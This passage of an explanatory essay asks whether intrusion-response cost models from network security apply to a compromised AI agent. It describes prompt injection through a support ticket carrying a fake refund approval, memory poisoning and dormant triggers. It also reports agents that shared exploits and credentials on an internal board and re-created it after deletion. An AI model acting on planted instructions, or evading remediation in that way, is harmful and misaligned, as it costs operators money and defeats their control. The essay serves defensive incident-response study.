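# Containing or restoring a compromised AI agent: do cost models from network intrusion response apply?

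## The choice after an AI agent is found to be compromised

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, and it pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop. Suppose an online retailer uses a customer-service agent to read support tickets, look up orders in a database and issue refunds. Someone files a ticket containing a paragraph written for the agent. It claims that a manager has approved a refund far above the usual limit, and that the approval also covers any later ticket that quotes a certain code. The agent issues the refund and saves the false approval to its memory. Two days later, an accounts clerk notices the unusual payments and traces them to the ticket. By then the agent is answering several hundred customers an hour, most of them correctly.

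The retailer is invented, but researchers have demonstrated most elements of the scenario. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing attacks on agents, includes a case in which the attacker planted fabricated manager approvals in a case note and an order record. One customer-service agent then granted store credit above the company's $100 cap, while agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.6 refused. Willison (2025) described a demonstration in which text in a support ticket could steer a coding assistant that had privileged access to a customer database. Supabase, the database company involved, stated in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* that no customer had reported a leak by that route.

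The retailer can cut the agent off at once by revoking its access to the refund system and the database. This stops the bad payments, but it also stops the service. Customers with honest complaints wait, staff work through the backlog by hand, and some buyers go elsewhere. The value lost while a service is down or degraded is called service loss. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a full shutdown of a customer-facing assistant as perhaps the safest choice, but a costly one.

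The retailer can instead keep the agent running while engineers prepare a clean copy, then switch over. Most customers notice nothing, but more bad refunds go out and the attacker has time to try for something more valuable. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, includes a similar scenario. An attacker gets into one component of a ticket-handling agent and from there reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

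Suppose, using made-up figures, that the clean copy takes six hours, the support service is worth $2,000 an hour, and the bad refunds run at $500 an hour. Shutting down costs $12,000 and carrying on costs $3,000. If both rates stay constant, carrying on costs less whenever the damage per hour is below the value of the service per hour, however long the clean copy takes. In at least one cost model from network security, letting part of an attack continue can also be cheaper. The retailer can estimate the value of the service fairly well from past sales. The damage rate is much less certain because it depends on what the attacker does next, and the $500 leaves out any harm to other people's data or money.

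### How an agent works, and where a compromise can sit

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The harness, the software layer around the model, does everything else. According to Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the harness prepares what the model reads, keeps the memory, offers and runs tools, supplies credentials, applies approval rules and feeds the results back.

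In each turn of the retailer's loop, the harness assembles a prompt from the company's instructions, the ticket and any relevant notes in memory. The model returns text that may include a request to use a tool, such as an order lookup. The harness checks the request against its approval rules, runs it with the credentials it holds, and adds the result to the next prompt. The loop repeats until the model returns a final reply. The harm a bad instruction can do therefore depends heavily on the harness. Matsuoka points out that the same malicious behaviour may yield only suspicious text in a chat window, fail harmlessly in a read-only test environment, or destroy data where the harness provides a command line and cloud credentials.

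An agent is compromised when planted instructions, poisoned memory, a tampered model or stolen credentials cause it to pursue goals its operator did not set. Planted instructions work because the model receives trusted instructions and outside data in a single input, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For example, a ticket reaches the model as text alongside the company's own rules, and the model may act on it as if it were one of those rules.

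Matsuoka sorts compromises by location, and most of the table below follows that scheme. The credentials row draws on the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance.

| Where the compromise sits | How it gets there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Current input | A ticket, email, web page or tool result carries instructions | Normally until the session ends, unless the agent copies the text somewhere durable |
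| Memory and reference documents | Someone poisons a stored note, a document or a record of past work | As long as the operator keeps the store |
| Harness | A malicious plugin, or a changed startup prompt, tool description or approval rule | Often across restarts, depending on the design |
| Model | Poisoned training data, or a tampered or substituted model file | As long as the operator uses that model file |
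| Credentials | An attacker steals the keys or tokens with which the agent identifies itself | Until the operator revokes them |

The rows matter to the retailer because they determine what counts as a "clean copy". Restarting the agent clears only the current input. A fresh copy that loads the old memory will also load the false approval and keep paying. Harm can also come long after the initial compromise. Matsuoka describes a two-stage attack in which one message stores a dormant rule and a later, ordinary-looking message triggers it, so the clerk who finds a suspicious ticket may have found only the second message.

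Attackers are working on these routes now. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory. By August, criminals were developing tools to plant instructions where agents would read them, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

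Leaving a compromised agent in service also gives an attacker more attempts. CAISI ran five attacks against an agent built on a model from October 2024, and the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times. Those rates describe an old model, but the reason for the rise still applies, because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. An hour without incident after the discovery is therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed.

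### When there is no attacker

An agent can also issue bad refunds without being attacked. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how memory causes agents to make mistakes, includes a scenario in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and starts giving them to customers who signed for their goods. The support-desk tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) cover failures with and without an attempt to deceive the agent. In one task, a customer's comment on a ticket falsely claims that a member of staff has already agreed to a full refund. In another, a user asks the agent to issue a credit, but no available tool can do so, and the agent fails if it tells the customer that the credit is on its way.

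The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also separates flaws inside the agent from attacks from outside, and adds a further class of threats that arise from the agent's interactions with tools and other agents. Security staff define "incident" in different ways. Meghnagi and colleagues define an AI security incident by the use of AI-specific attack methods, which would exclude the over-generous refunds. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes violations of security and acceptable-use policies and does not require an attacker.

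The broader definition suits the operator's problem better. The company loses money at the same rate whether a fraudster or the agent's own bad habit causes the loss, and stopping the agent interrupts the same service. Such cases also occur outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, believes happened in real use. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents took over a wiki, the company classed the episode as misalignment, meaning a failure to follow human intentions.

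The repair depends on whether there was an attacker. After an attack, engineers can look for the entry point and close it. If there was no attacker, the fault may lie in the model itself, in which case a clean copy will have it too. Scientific American described a case at OpenAI in which agents had turned an internal software repository into a message board, where they shared exploits and credentials for weeks. The company rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents re-created the board by another method and resumed sharing.

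### Containment, isolation, eradication and recovery

Incident responders have standard names for the stages of dealing with a compromise. The current US reference is Special Publication 800-61 revision 3 (Nelson and colleagues), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in April 2025 to replace the 2012 version.

In that guide, containment means preventing an incident from expanding. One way to do this is isolation, which cuts a component's connections or authority. Nelson and colleagues do not define isolation separately, but one of their examples of containment is moving a compromised machine to an isolated network for repair. For the retailer, isolation would mean revoking the agent's access to the refund system. Requiring a person to approve every refund would also contain the damage, without isolating the agent.

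Eradication removes whatever would let the compromise persist or return, including malware, hijacked accounts and the weakness that let the attacker in. The retailer would delete the false approval from memory, search for others like it, and change how the agent handles claims of approval inside tickets. Recovery returns systems to normal operation and confirms that they work. It includes restoring from clean backups, rebuilding systems and changing passwords. Nelson and colleagues advise checking the backups for signs of compromise before using them.

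The stages can overlap, since the guide allows recovery to start while the response is still under way. The retailer's second course goes further by starting recovery before containment. Nelson and colleagues discuss a related delay, in which responders steer an attacker into a closed test environment to gather evidence. They warn that this delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems, and they say responders should consult the legal department first. The same danger applies to the retailer, even though its reason for delaying is revenue.

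The guide is less definite about how to weigh such a delay. Nelson and colleagues name factors for setting priorities, including how critical the asset is, how the incident affects operations and data, and how recoverable the damage is. They leave each organisation to build its own set of factors, which can be simple or very complex. Cost models are meant to turn factors like these into numbers.

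### Dependency graphs and attack graphs

To put numbers on the choice, a defender needs to know what stops working when a component goes offline, and what an attacker can do if it stays online. A dependency graph describes the first. Its nodes are components and services, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first needs the second in order to work. The retailer's has three nodes:

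support chat → agent → order database

If the database fails, the agent and the support chat fail too. If the retailer isolates the agent, the chat stops but the database keeps running. In general, every service reached by following the arrows backwards from an offline component is at risk. A fuller graph would also record fallbacks, such as staff who can answer the chat so that it slows down instead of stopping. Nelson and colleagues recommend this kind of knowledge, though not graphs specifically, because understanding critical dependencies helps an organisation decide what to deal with and restore first.

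An attack graph describes the second. Its nodes are steps in an attack, and an arrow means that success at one step makes the next one possible. Suppose that the attacker in the retailer's case moves on from refunds to customer data:

agent reads planted ticket → agent retrieves customer records → agent emails records to attacker

Blocking any step prevents those after it. If the retailer removes the agent's ability to send email, the agent may still retrieve the records but cannot email them out. Real attack graphs branch, and blocking one branch may leave others open. In Matsuoka's graph, a dormant instruction can reach many agents through a tampered release, through memory poisoned after release, or from another agent. Closing one of these routes leaves the other two open, but a control outside the model that reliably blocks the harmful action stops an attack by any of them.

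The retailer's agent appears in both graphs. Isolating it takes down the support chat in the first graph and halts the theft in the second. A network cost model puts a price on both the lost service and the prevented theft. It also needs estimates of how fast the attack spreads and what recovery costs, a decision about whose losses count, and a rule for choosing between the totals.

Network cost models were developed for machines that an intruder had broken into. The retailer's agent may pay out refunds to a fraudster even though its server has no malware on it and no stolen password is in use. Meghnagi and colleagues similarly note that when a manipulated chatbot reveals another user's data, the exchange looks like any other successful request at the network level. This raises the question of which parts of a network cost model still hold when the compromised component is an agent.

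## How network defenders put a price on a response

The basic rule in network cost models is to respond to an attack only when the damage it would do exceeds the cost of responding. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues applied this rule to intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. They gave each attack a damage cost, the harm it does if nobody stops it, and a response cost, which includes staff time and downtime for repairs. If the damage cost is lower, the system only logs the attack.

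The costs are points on a relative scale, because the researchers doubted that anyone could turn every factor into dollars. Their base values, before any adjustment for the importance of the target, were:

| What the attacker does | Damage cost | Response cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains full control of a machine | 100 | 40 or 60 | Respond |
| Gains an ordinary user's access | 50 | 20 or 40 | Respond |
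| Makes a service unavailable | 30 | 10 or 15 | Respond |
| Probes the network for information | 2 | 5 or 7 | Log only |

More complex attacks have higher response costs. To adjust for the target, Lee and colleagues multiply the damage cost by a number from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall, so making a firewall unavailable has a damage cost of 150 points. They suggest adjusting response costs in the same way. The target's importance would then cancel out, and the decision to respond would depend only on the type of attack.

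The rule was tested on recorded traffic from a simulated military network. Responding to every detected attack cost between 27,105 and 28,255 points in total, depending on the detection method. Responding only when the damage cost was higher than the response cost cut the total by about 9%, to between 24,646 and 25,776. The lowest possible total was 24,046. The test assumed that a correct response prevents all the damage.

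The result depends on how the defender assigns the points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting from the attacks the defender wants to ignore. If probes do 2 points of damage and the defender wants to ignore them, the response cost should be higher, say 20. Setting costs this way keeps decisions consistent with the defender's existing judgement, but it cannot show that the judgement was right.

Only damage that a response can still prevent should count in its favour. Lee and colleagues compare the response cost with the worst damage an attack could do, while accepting that some of that damage may already have happened. In the retailer's case, the refunds paid before the clerk noticed them are lost whatever the retailer does next.

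Lee and colleagues included a penalty for interrupting a legitimate user after a false alarm, but they did not model how an outage spreads to other services. Toth and Kruegel addressed this in the same year in *Evaluating the Impact of Automated Intrusion Response Mechanisms*. According to *ADEPTS*, by Foo, Wu and colleagues, Toth and Kruegel's system uses a network model to estimate how a response affects services, then picks the response with the smallest penalty.

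### ADEPTS: following the attacker's next step

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of each attack separately, so their rule calls for no response to a probe, even one that prepares for a break-in. ADEPTS, which Foo and colleagues built in 2005, uses an attack graph to account for such sequences. The graph's nodes are goals an attacker might reach, such as running code on a web server or stealing customer data. The team tested ADEPTS on a mock online bookshop with two web servers, a database, a bank and a warehouse. The bookshop's graph had 57 nodes and 1,148 edges.

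When an alarm arrives, ADEPTS estimates how likely it is that the attacker has reached each goal. It takes the highest likelihood among the earlier steps if any one of them is enough to reach the goal, or the lowest if the attacker needs all of them. It then averages the result with the confidence in any alarm for the goal itself.

Suppose an attacker can run code on a server by exploiting either of two flaws, with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3, and an alarm for running code has a confidence of 0.4. ADEPTS averages the higher likelihood, 0.8, with the alarm's confidence to get 0.6. Because this exceeds the threshold of 0.5, it treats the attacker's goal of running code as reached.

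It then finds the reached goals that lead directly to goals the attacker has not yet reached, and responds there. An aggressive setting also allows responses on weaker evidence. ADEPTS scores each available response as follows:

response index = a × effectiveness − b × disruptiveness

The operator sets the weights a and b. ADEPTS uses the response with the highest score, provided that score is above a minimum. It lowers a response's effectiveness score if the attack gets past it, and raises the score if no more alarms follow. In one test, the attacker reached the final goal on the first run. By the sixth run, ADEPTS stopped the attack much earlier by rebooting the web server's machine as soon as the intruder opened a command shell. The feedback adjusts only effectiveness, so ADEPTS can learn that a reboot works but not how many sales are lost because of it.

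Foo and colleagues measured the outcome with a separate score called survivability. It starts at 1,000 and falls by a fixed weight for each transaction that becomes unavailable and each security goal that fails. An outage lowers the score whether the attacker or the response caused it.

The five types of transaction, including browsing, ordering and charging a card, have a combined weight of 45. A single illegal process has a weight of 50, and a leak of customer information 100. With these weights, closing the whole shop lowers the score less than letting the attacker run one illegal process. The formula also has no term for time, so an outage of five minutes lowers the score as much as one of six hours, even though the retailer's choice depends on how long the outage lasts.

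In a data-theft test, ADEPTS stopped the attack at the first step when the attacker paused for at least four seconds between steps, but only at the last step when the attacker didn't pause. Human responders are much slower than ADEPTS. Foo and colleagues cite a simulation by Cohen in which 80% of attacks succeeded when defenders took ten hours to respond after detection.

### Pricing the attack and the response on one graph

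The weights in ADEPTS cover several kinds of harm, but Foo and colleagues set them by hand for one shop. In *Cost evaluation for intrusion response using dependency graphs*, Kheir, Debar and colleagues (2009) instead calculated how harm to one service affects the services that depend on it. They tracked losses of confidentiality (someone sees data they should not), integrity (someone changes data or a system without permission) and availability (a service stops working).

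Each dependency has a matrix of weights, because one kind of harm can cause another. Suppose the retailer's order database suffers a confidentiality impact of 0.8 and an integrity impact of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, while remaining available. With made-up weights, the effect on the support agent might be:

| Harm to the database | Weight | Harm to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, 0.8 | 0.5 | Confidentiality, 0.4 |
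| Integrity, 0.5 | 1.0 | Integrity, 0.5 |
| Integrity, 0.5 | 0.4 | Availability, 0.2 |

The last row represents the time the agent loses because some orders contain wrong information. The same calculation then runs from the agent to the support chat, and so on through the graph.

Kheir and colleagues note that confidentiality and integrity impacts may spread only while the underlying components are available. If the retailer takes the database offline, the agent can no longer pass on the database's data or act on errors in it, but the agent also loses the service. Isolation therefore replaces one kind of impact with another, and the graph puts both on the same scale. The researchers' implementation used ratings from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way to describe the severity of software flaws.

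Two papers from 2010 explain why this common scale matters. *Ex-SDF*, by Kheir, Cuppens-Bouhlahia and colleagues, points out that ordinary responses mostly harm availability, while intrusions can also harm confidentiality and integrity. It argues that choosing a response by its own cost is meaningless without the cost of the intrusion for comparison. By that argument, a system that only minimises the penalty of its responses, as Toth and Kruegel's does, has only half the information it needs. *A service dependency model for cost-sensitive intrusion response* criticises earlier cost methods for favouring availability over confidentiality and integrity. Its model includes both the collateral damage from a response and the intrusion costs the response prevents.

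Debar's 2015 presentation, *Towards a quantitative approach to attack response*, describes searching down the chain of dependencies for a suitable place to apply a response, and up the chain for the services the response would damage.

### Return on response investment

Once a defender has estimated these costs, the next step is to rank the possible responses. Gonzalez-Granadillo, Ponchel and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection*, describe an index called return on response investment, or RORI:

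RORI = ((ICb − RC) − OC) / (CD + OC) × 100

- ICb is the impact of the intrusion if nobody responds.
- RC is the combined impact of the intrusion and the response.
- OC is the operational cost of setting up and deploying the response.
- CD is the collateral damage, meaning costs that the response adds and that do not come from the intrusion.

Suppose the retailer considers having staff approve every refund during the six hours it takes to prepare a clean agent. Without a response, the agent pays out $3,000 in bad refunds. With approvals, it still pays out $300, and slower service costs $900, so RC is $1,200. OC is the $300 of staff time, and CD is the same $900 from slower service. The index is (3,000 − 1,200 − 300) / (900 + 300) × 100, or 125.

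Shutting the agent down scores much worse. The service loss is $12,000, and if revoking the agent's access costs $200, the index is about −75. Shutdown would get a positive score only if the expected damage from the intrusion exceeded $12,200. The ranking therefore depends heavily on ICb, the number the retailer knows least about.

The formula also gives no value for keeping the agent running without any response, because RC then equals ICb, OC and CD are both zero, and the result is zero divided by zero. This is a serious gap, since a 2019 cost model found that letting part of an attack continue can be cheaper. Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues identify two further faults: the formula ignores the size of the infrastructure, and it requires absolute values for ICb and RC, which are harder to estimate than the ratio between them.

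A ratio can also favour cheap responses that prevent little damage. Suppose one response costs $10 and prevents $110 of damage, another costs $1,000 and prevents $5,000, and neither causes collateral damage. The first scores 1,000 and the second 400, although the second leaves the company $3,900 better off than the first.

The improved version of the index is:

RORI = ((ALE × RM) − ARC) / (ARC + AIV) × 100

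ALE is the loss expected over a year without security measures, and RM is the share of the risk that the response removes. ARC is the yearly cost of the response, including collateral damage, and AIV is the yearly value of the infrastructure. Doing nothing removes no risk and costs nothing, so it now scores zero. The constant AIV in the denominator also reduces the advantage of very cheap responses. If AIV is $10,000 in the example above, the scores change to about 1 and 36, so the second response now scores higher.

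Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues report that they can estimate the inputs after three or four hours of discussion and some simple simulations. They convert verbal ratings into money: a "minor" loss of assets becomes $1,000 and a "serious" one $1,000,000. With values this far apart, the choice of rating can decide the result. The figures are also annual, which suits choosing between permanent safeguards better than making a decision about one agent over six hours.

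### Survivor: protecting core functions

In *Survivor* (2019), Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues avoided dollar values because they assumed operators lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions. Their system restores a compromised service on a Linux machine from a saved state, then restricts what the service can do, because it still has the flaw that let the attacker in. In their tests, restoring a service took less than a third of a second on average.

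An administrator rates the cost of each response for each service on a scale from "none" to "critical". A response is critical if it would disable a core function, and Survivor never uses critical responses. The administrator also rates the harm from different malicious behaviours, while security experts rate how well each response works. Survivor then chooses in three steps:

1. It removes every response with a critical cost.
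2. It removes every response that another one beats on cost or performance without being worse on the other.
3. It scores the rest, giving performance more weight when the risk is high and cost more weight when the risk is low.

The risk depends on the harm from the behaviour and the detector's confidence that an intrusion is happening. Chevalier and colleagues tested the method on Gitea, a code-hosting service, with ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment. Making the whole file system read-only would stop the encryption but make Gitea unusable, so Survivor excluded that response. Three responses remained after the second step.

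The ratings convert to numbers, with "low" as 0.3, "moderate" as 0.5, "high" as 0.8 and "very high" as 0.9. A response's score is its performance times the risk, plus one minus its cost times one minus the risk:

| Response | Cost | Performance | Score at high risk | Score at low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make all files read-only except login sessions | High | Very high | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Make all code repositories read-only | Moderate | Moderate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
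| Make only important repositories read-only | Low | Low | 0.38 | 0.58 |

When the detector was confident, Survivor chose a response that let users download code but not upload changes, and the ransomware could not return. When the detector wrongly considered the intrusion very unlikely, Survivor chose a mild response, and the ransomware encrypted many of the less important repositories. In a false alarm, the mild response would have caused little disruption.

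The rule about core functions is simple to apply, but it takes effect before Survivor assesses the risk, so no amount of expected damage can bring back a critical response. If the retailer rated issuing refunds as a core function of its agent, Survivor could not revoke the agent's access to the refund system, however many bad refunds the agent paid. Chevalier and colleagues note that stopping a service would be the most effective response and that their model allows it, but they consider only responses that keep the service available. They also leave out the effects on dependent services when selecting a response, although they suggest adding them later.

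### Deciding when to act

Survivor uses the detector's confidence at the moment of an alert. A defender may gain from waiting for another alert, but risks more damage if the attack is real. *Game-Theoretic Intrusion Response and Recovery* (Zonouz, 2011) models the problem as a game in which the defender and the attacker take turns, so the defender has to consider what the attacker may do after each response. In the game, the defender also cannot see the full state of the system.

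Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a thesis that appeared online in 2025, develops this sequential approach further. The defender does not know whether an attack is under way and must judge from alerts and other measurements. The aim is to stop attacks quickly while keeping services running. In the standard form of such a problem, the defender looks for the strategy that minimises expected total cost:

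E[c(s₁, a₁) + γ c(s₂, a₂) + γ² c(s₃, a₃) + …]

Here s is the true state of the system at each step, and a is the defender's action. The function c gives the cost of that step, including attack damage and lost service. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The defender cannot see s directly, so the strategy depends on a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given the evidence so far.

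Hammar's thesis treats intrusion prevention as an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender decides at each step whether to wait or act. It uses threshold strategies, where the defender acts once the evidence of an attack is strong enough.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the retailer suspects an attack that would cost $5,000 an hour, and that its support service is worth $2,000 an hour. Over the next hour alone, shutting down costs $2,000, while waiting has an expected cost of $5,000 times the probability of an attack. Shutting down is therefore cheaper once that probability passes 40%. The full problem also includes damage in later hours and the value of new evidence, both of which can move the threshold.

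Hammar built an emulated copy of an organisation's computer systems and used measurements from it to model the attack and defence. An algorithm optimised response strategies in simulation, and Hammar then evaluated them in the emulated copy. Hammar reports that this solved the open problem of demonstrating optimal intrusion response on an IT infrastructure. Earlier systems with guarantees of optimality were supported only by mathematics or simulation.

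"Optimal" here means best on the stated objective, so if c leaves out harm to a customer, the optimal strategy won't account for that harm.

### Whose losses count

A compromised service can harm outsiders even while it keeps working. Two of the malicious programs that Chevalier and colleagues used to test Survivor, Hakai and Linux.Rex.1, can take part in attacks on other people's machines. The administrator rates such behaviour in the context of the affected service, and Survivor has no separate rating for harm to the people under attack.

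ADEPTS comes closer to counting harm to others, because Foo and colleagues gave weights to stolen customer data and unauthorised card charges. But the weights are fixed, so leaking a single record counts as much as leaking the whole customer database. The improved RORI includes legal costs, damage to reputation and lost customers, which reflect harm to others only to the extent that the company ends up paying for it.

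| Model | Availability | Confidentiality | Integrity | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Outages, repair time and interrupted users | Through unauthorised access and the target's importance | Through unauthorised access | No separate cost |
| ADEPTS, by Foo and colleagues | Fixed weight per lost transaction | Fixed weight per leak or illegal file read | Fixed weight per corrupted database or illegal file change | Some harm to customers, at fixed weights |
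| Dependency model, by Kheir and colleagues | Spreads through the graph | Spreads through the graph | Spreads through the graph | Only if the graph includes them |
| Improved RORI, by Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues | Lost revenue and collateral damage | Lost data and a threat rating | A threat rating | Only as legal, reputational or revenue losses to the company |
| Survivor, by Chevalier and colleagues | Rated for each service, with core functions protected | Rated as a malicious behaviour | Rated as a malicious behaviour | No separate rating |
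| Sequential model, by Hammar | Part of the aim of keeping services running | Depends on the cost function | Depends on the cost function | Only if the cost function includes them |

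## When letting an attack continue costs less: the cost-impact model

*Efficient attack countermeasure selection accounting for recovery and action costs* (Soikkeli, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) showed that a company can sometimes lose less by letting part of an attack continue while it restores the services its customers use. Earlier cost indices mostly compared the cost of a response with the damage it would prevent. Soikkeli and colleagues also count the time and money that repairs take, and they add up all the costs over a chosen period, called the time horizon. Over that period, stopping the attacker immediately can cost more than a response that restores service sooner.

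### Joining the attack graph to the dependency graph

The model builds on work by the security researcher Massimiliano Albanese. In a talk at George Mason University, Albanese (2011) presented a way to join an attack graph to a dependency graph, so that an analyst can trace a known software flaw to the services an attacker could harm through it. Albanese and Jajodia (2018), in *A Graphical Model to Assess the Impact of Multi-Step Attacks*, argued that neither graph alone accurately shows an attack's impact. For example, an attack graph can show that an intruder could get from a web server to a database, but not whether any customer would notice. They combined the two in an impact assessment graph, mainly to help a company decide which weaknesses to fix.

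Each node on the attack side is an exploit, the use of a particular flaw in a particular component. Each node on the dependency side is an application with an availability between 0 and 1, the share of its normal service that it currently provides. The number η (eta) connects the two sides by giving the share of a component's availability that an exploit removes. For example, an exploit with an η of 0.7 leaves the component with 30% of its availability.

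A component can also lose availability because its suppliers, the components it depends on, are failing. The model has three kinds of dependency:

| Dependency | Rule | Result with one supplier at 1 and one at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 if at least one supplier is fully available, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Degraded | The average of the suppliers' availabilities | 0.7 |
| Strict | 1 if every supplier is fully available, otherwise 0 | 0 |

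Under the redundant and strict rules, any partial failure counts as a complete one. Two backup servers that are each running at 90% count as no backup, and a component that strictly depends on a supplier running at 30% stops working.

The model combines direct damage with damage from suppliers in one formula:

s(h, t) = f(status of h's suppliers at time t) × (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × …

Here s(h, t) is the availability of component h at time t, f is one of the three rules in the table, and each exploit still in effect on h adds a factor of (1 − η). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the retailer's support agent has a degraded dependency on the order database and a product catalogue, whose availabilities average 0.7. If an attack halves the agent's own capacity, the agent's availability is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. When engineers replace the agent with a clean copy, the exploit's factor drops out and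 the agent's availability returns to 0.7.

The earlier formula could not represent that repair because it carried a component's low status into the next period. It also did not allow several exploits to damage the same component directly.

Soikkeli and colleagues also changed how the graph assigns value. Albanese and Jajodia gave every component a fixed value, but the 2019 model gives value only to the final services, the ones customers use. An internal component matters only through its effect on those services. If a shop is already offline, the database behind it therefore has no value until the database is the only thing keeping the shop closed.

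### Pricing outages, patches and repairs

The service loss from a component is the value that customers lose because the component's availability has changed:

g(h, t) = sum over final services of: value × (availability if h had kept its previous status − availability with h's present status)

If a component's failure takes down a shop worth 10 units per period, the service loss is 10, or 0 if the shop is already down for another reason. Engineers can therefore take a component offline for repair without adding to the service loss while the services that depend on it are already down.

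The defender can patch a component or recover it. Patching removes a flaw but does not clean a component that the attacker already controls. Recovery replaces the component with a clean, working copy that still has the flaw. In the retailer's case, changing how the agent handles claims of approval would be a patch, and replacing both the agent and its poisoned memory would be recovery.

The cost of a patch is:

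patching cost = direct cost + service loss while the affected components are offline

Recovery has a cost of the same form. To decide whether to recover a component, the defender forecasts the service loss up to the end of the time horizon with and without recovery. Without recovery, the component provides nothing for the whole period, whereas with recovery it provides nothing only until recovery is finished and then works normally. The defender goes ahead if the reduction in loss is greater than the cost of recovery.

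Suppose the retailer's agent had stopped working, the support service was worth $2,000 an hour, and a clean copy would be ready in six hours. Over a 24-hour horizon, the loss is $48,000 without recovery and $12,000 with it, so recovery is worth up to $36,000. Over an eight-hour horizon, it is worth at most $4,000. The defender chooses the horizon, and a short one makes recovery look like a poor investment.

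For patches, the model uses a benefit formula:

benefit = (expected attack frequency × periods left × long-run improvement) + immediate improvement − direct cost

Both improvements come from comparing a forecast with the patch to one without it. Each forecast lists the paths the attacker could take over the next few periods, weights them by probability, and includes the cost of recovery as well as lost service. It also allows for the chance that the attacker moves before the patch takes effect. The immediate improvement is often negative, because patching a working component takes it offline for a while.

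The expected attack frequency roughly estimates how likely an attacker is to return to the same flaw. It is the probability of one attack step raised to the power of the number of steps on the shortest unpatched path to the flaw from outside the network. If each step has a probability of 0.3, the expected frequency is 0.3 for a flaw one step from outside and 0.027 for a flaw three steps in.

This difference can decide whether a patch is worthwhile. For example, a patch might have a direct cost of 2, cause an immediate loss of 5, and then bring a gain of 4 in each period when the attack recurs, with ten periods left. At the entrance, its benefit is 0.3 × 10 × 4 − 5 − 2, or 5. Three steps in, the benefit is about −6, so the defender should leave the flaw unpatched for now.

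The defender applies the patch with the highest benefit, if that benefit is positive. To keep the calculation manageable on large networks, Soikkeli and colleagues consider only patches near the entrance and at the edge of the current attack, and assess each one separately.

### After component C falls

The sample network, from Albanese and Jajodia, belongs to a small organisation with an online shop and an order-tracking service. The shop relies on component A and the tracking service on component C, and an attacker can enter through either. B and D are local caches for the two services, E and F run the internal logic, and G is the central database.

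Suppose an attacker exploits C. Order tracking stops immediately, and the attacker can now move to D or F, and from there to G. Taking D does no further harm for the moment, because D only supports C, which is already down, but taking F would also stop the shop.

A defender who cares only about containment patches F, the most damaging of the attacker's next targets. If the attacker moves to D instead, the defender patches G. The defender turns to C and D only after that, so order tracking is down the whole time. Patching F and G also takes healthy components offline, so the defence may stop the shop even though the attacker has not touched it.

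The alternative is to patch and recover C immediately and leave F exposed. If the attacker has not moved beyond C, nothing more is needed. If the attacker has already reached F, or even G, those components also need recovery, but the services are down by then, so taking these components offline does no further harm.

Soikkeli and colleagues describe this example without adding up the costs. The table below adds them up, using a made-up value of 10 units per period for each service. A patch takes two periods and costs 2 units, and recovery takes one period and costs 3, as in the paper's simulations. For simplicity, the defender does one job at a time, and both services stop while F or G is offline.

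| Plan | What the attacker does | Shop down | Tracking down | Direct cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch F first | Stays at C | 2 periods | 5 periods | 7 | 77 |
| Patch F first | Moves to D | 4 periods | 8 periods | 12 | 132 |
| Repair C first | Stays at C | None | 3 periods | 5 | 35 |
| Repair C first | Reaches F and G | 5 periods | 5 periods | 11 | 111 |

Repairing C first costs less whether or not the attacker advances. Patching F first protects the shop from the attacker by closing it for two periods, and it also delays the return of order tracking by two periods. The difference in cost would be smaller if the team could patch F and repair C at the same time.

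The result also depends on how long recovery and patching take. Soikkeli and colleagues note that accepting the worst case can still be cheaper if recovery is faster than patching. Suppose instead that recovery takes four periods and a patch takes one. Repairing C first now costs 55 if the attacker stays put and 271 if the attacker reaches F and G, while patching F first costs 77 and 142 in the same two cases. If the attacker is equally likely to advance under either plan, repairing C first is cheaper only when that likelihood is below about 15%.

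This second set of numbers better fits an operator who needs hours to prepare a clean copy but can close off the attacker's next target in minutes. For that operator, containment may well be the better choice under the model.

### Simulated attacks

To test the method, Soikkeli and colleagues simulated attacks and compared three rules for choosing patches:

- The containment-first rule patches the component that would do the most damage if the attacker took it next. The researchers adapted it from Albanese and Jajodia's method, which its creators had not proposed for automatic responses.
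- The patch-the-latest-exploit rule closes the flaw the attacker has just used and leaves healthy components alone. It ignores costs.
- The cost-impact method applies the patch with the highest benefit, or none.

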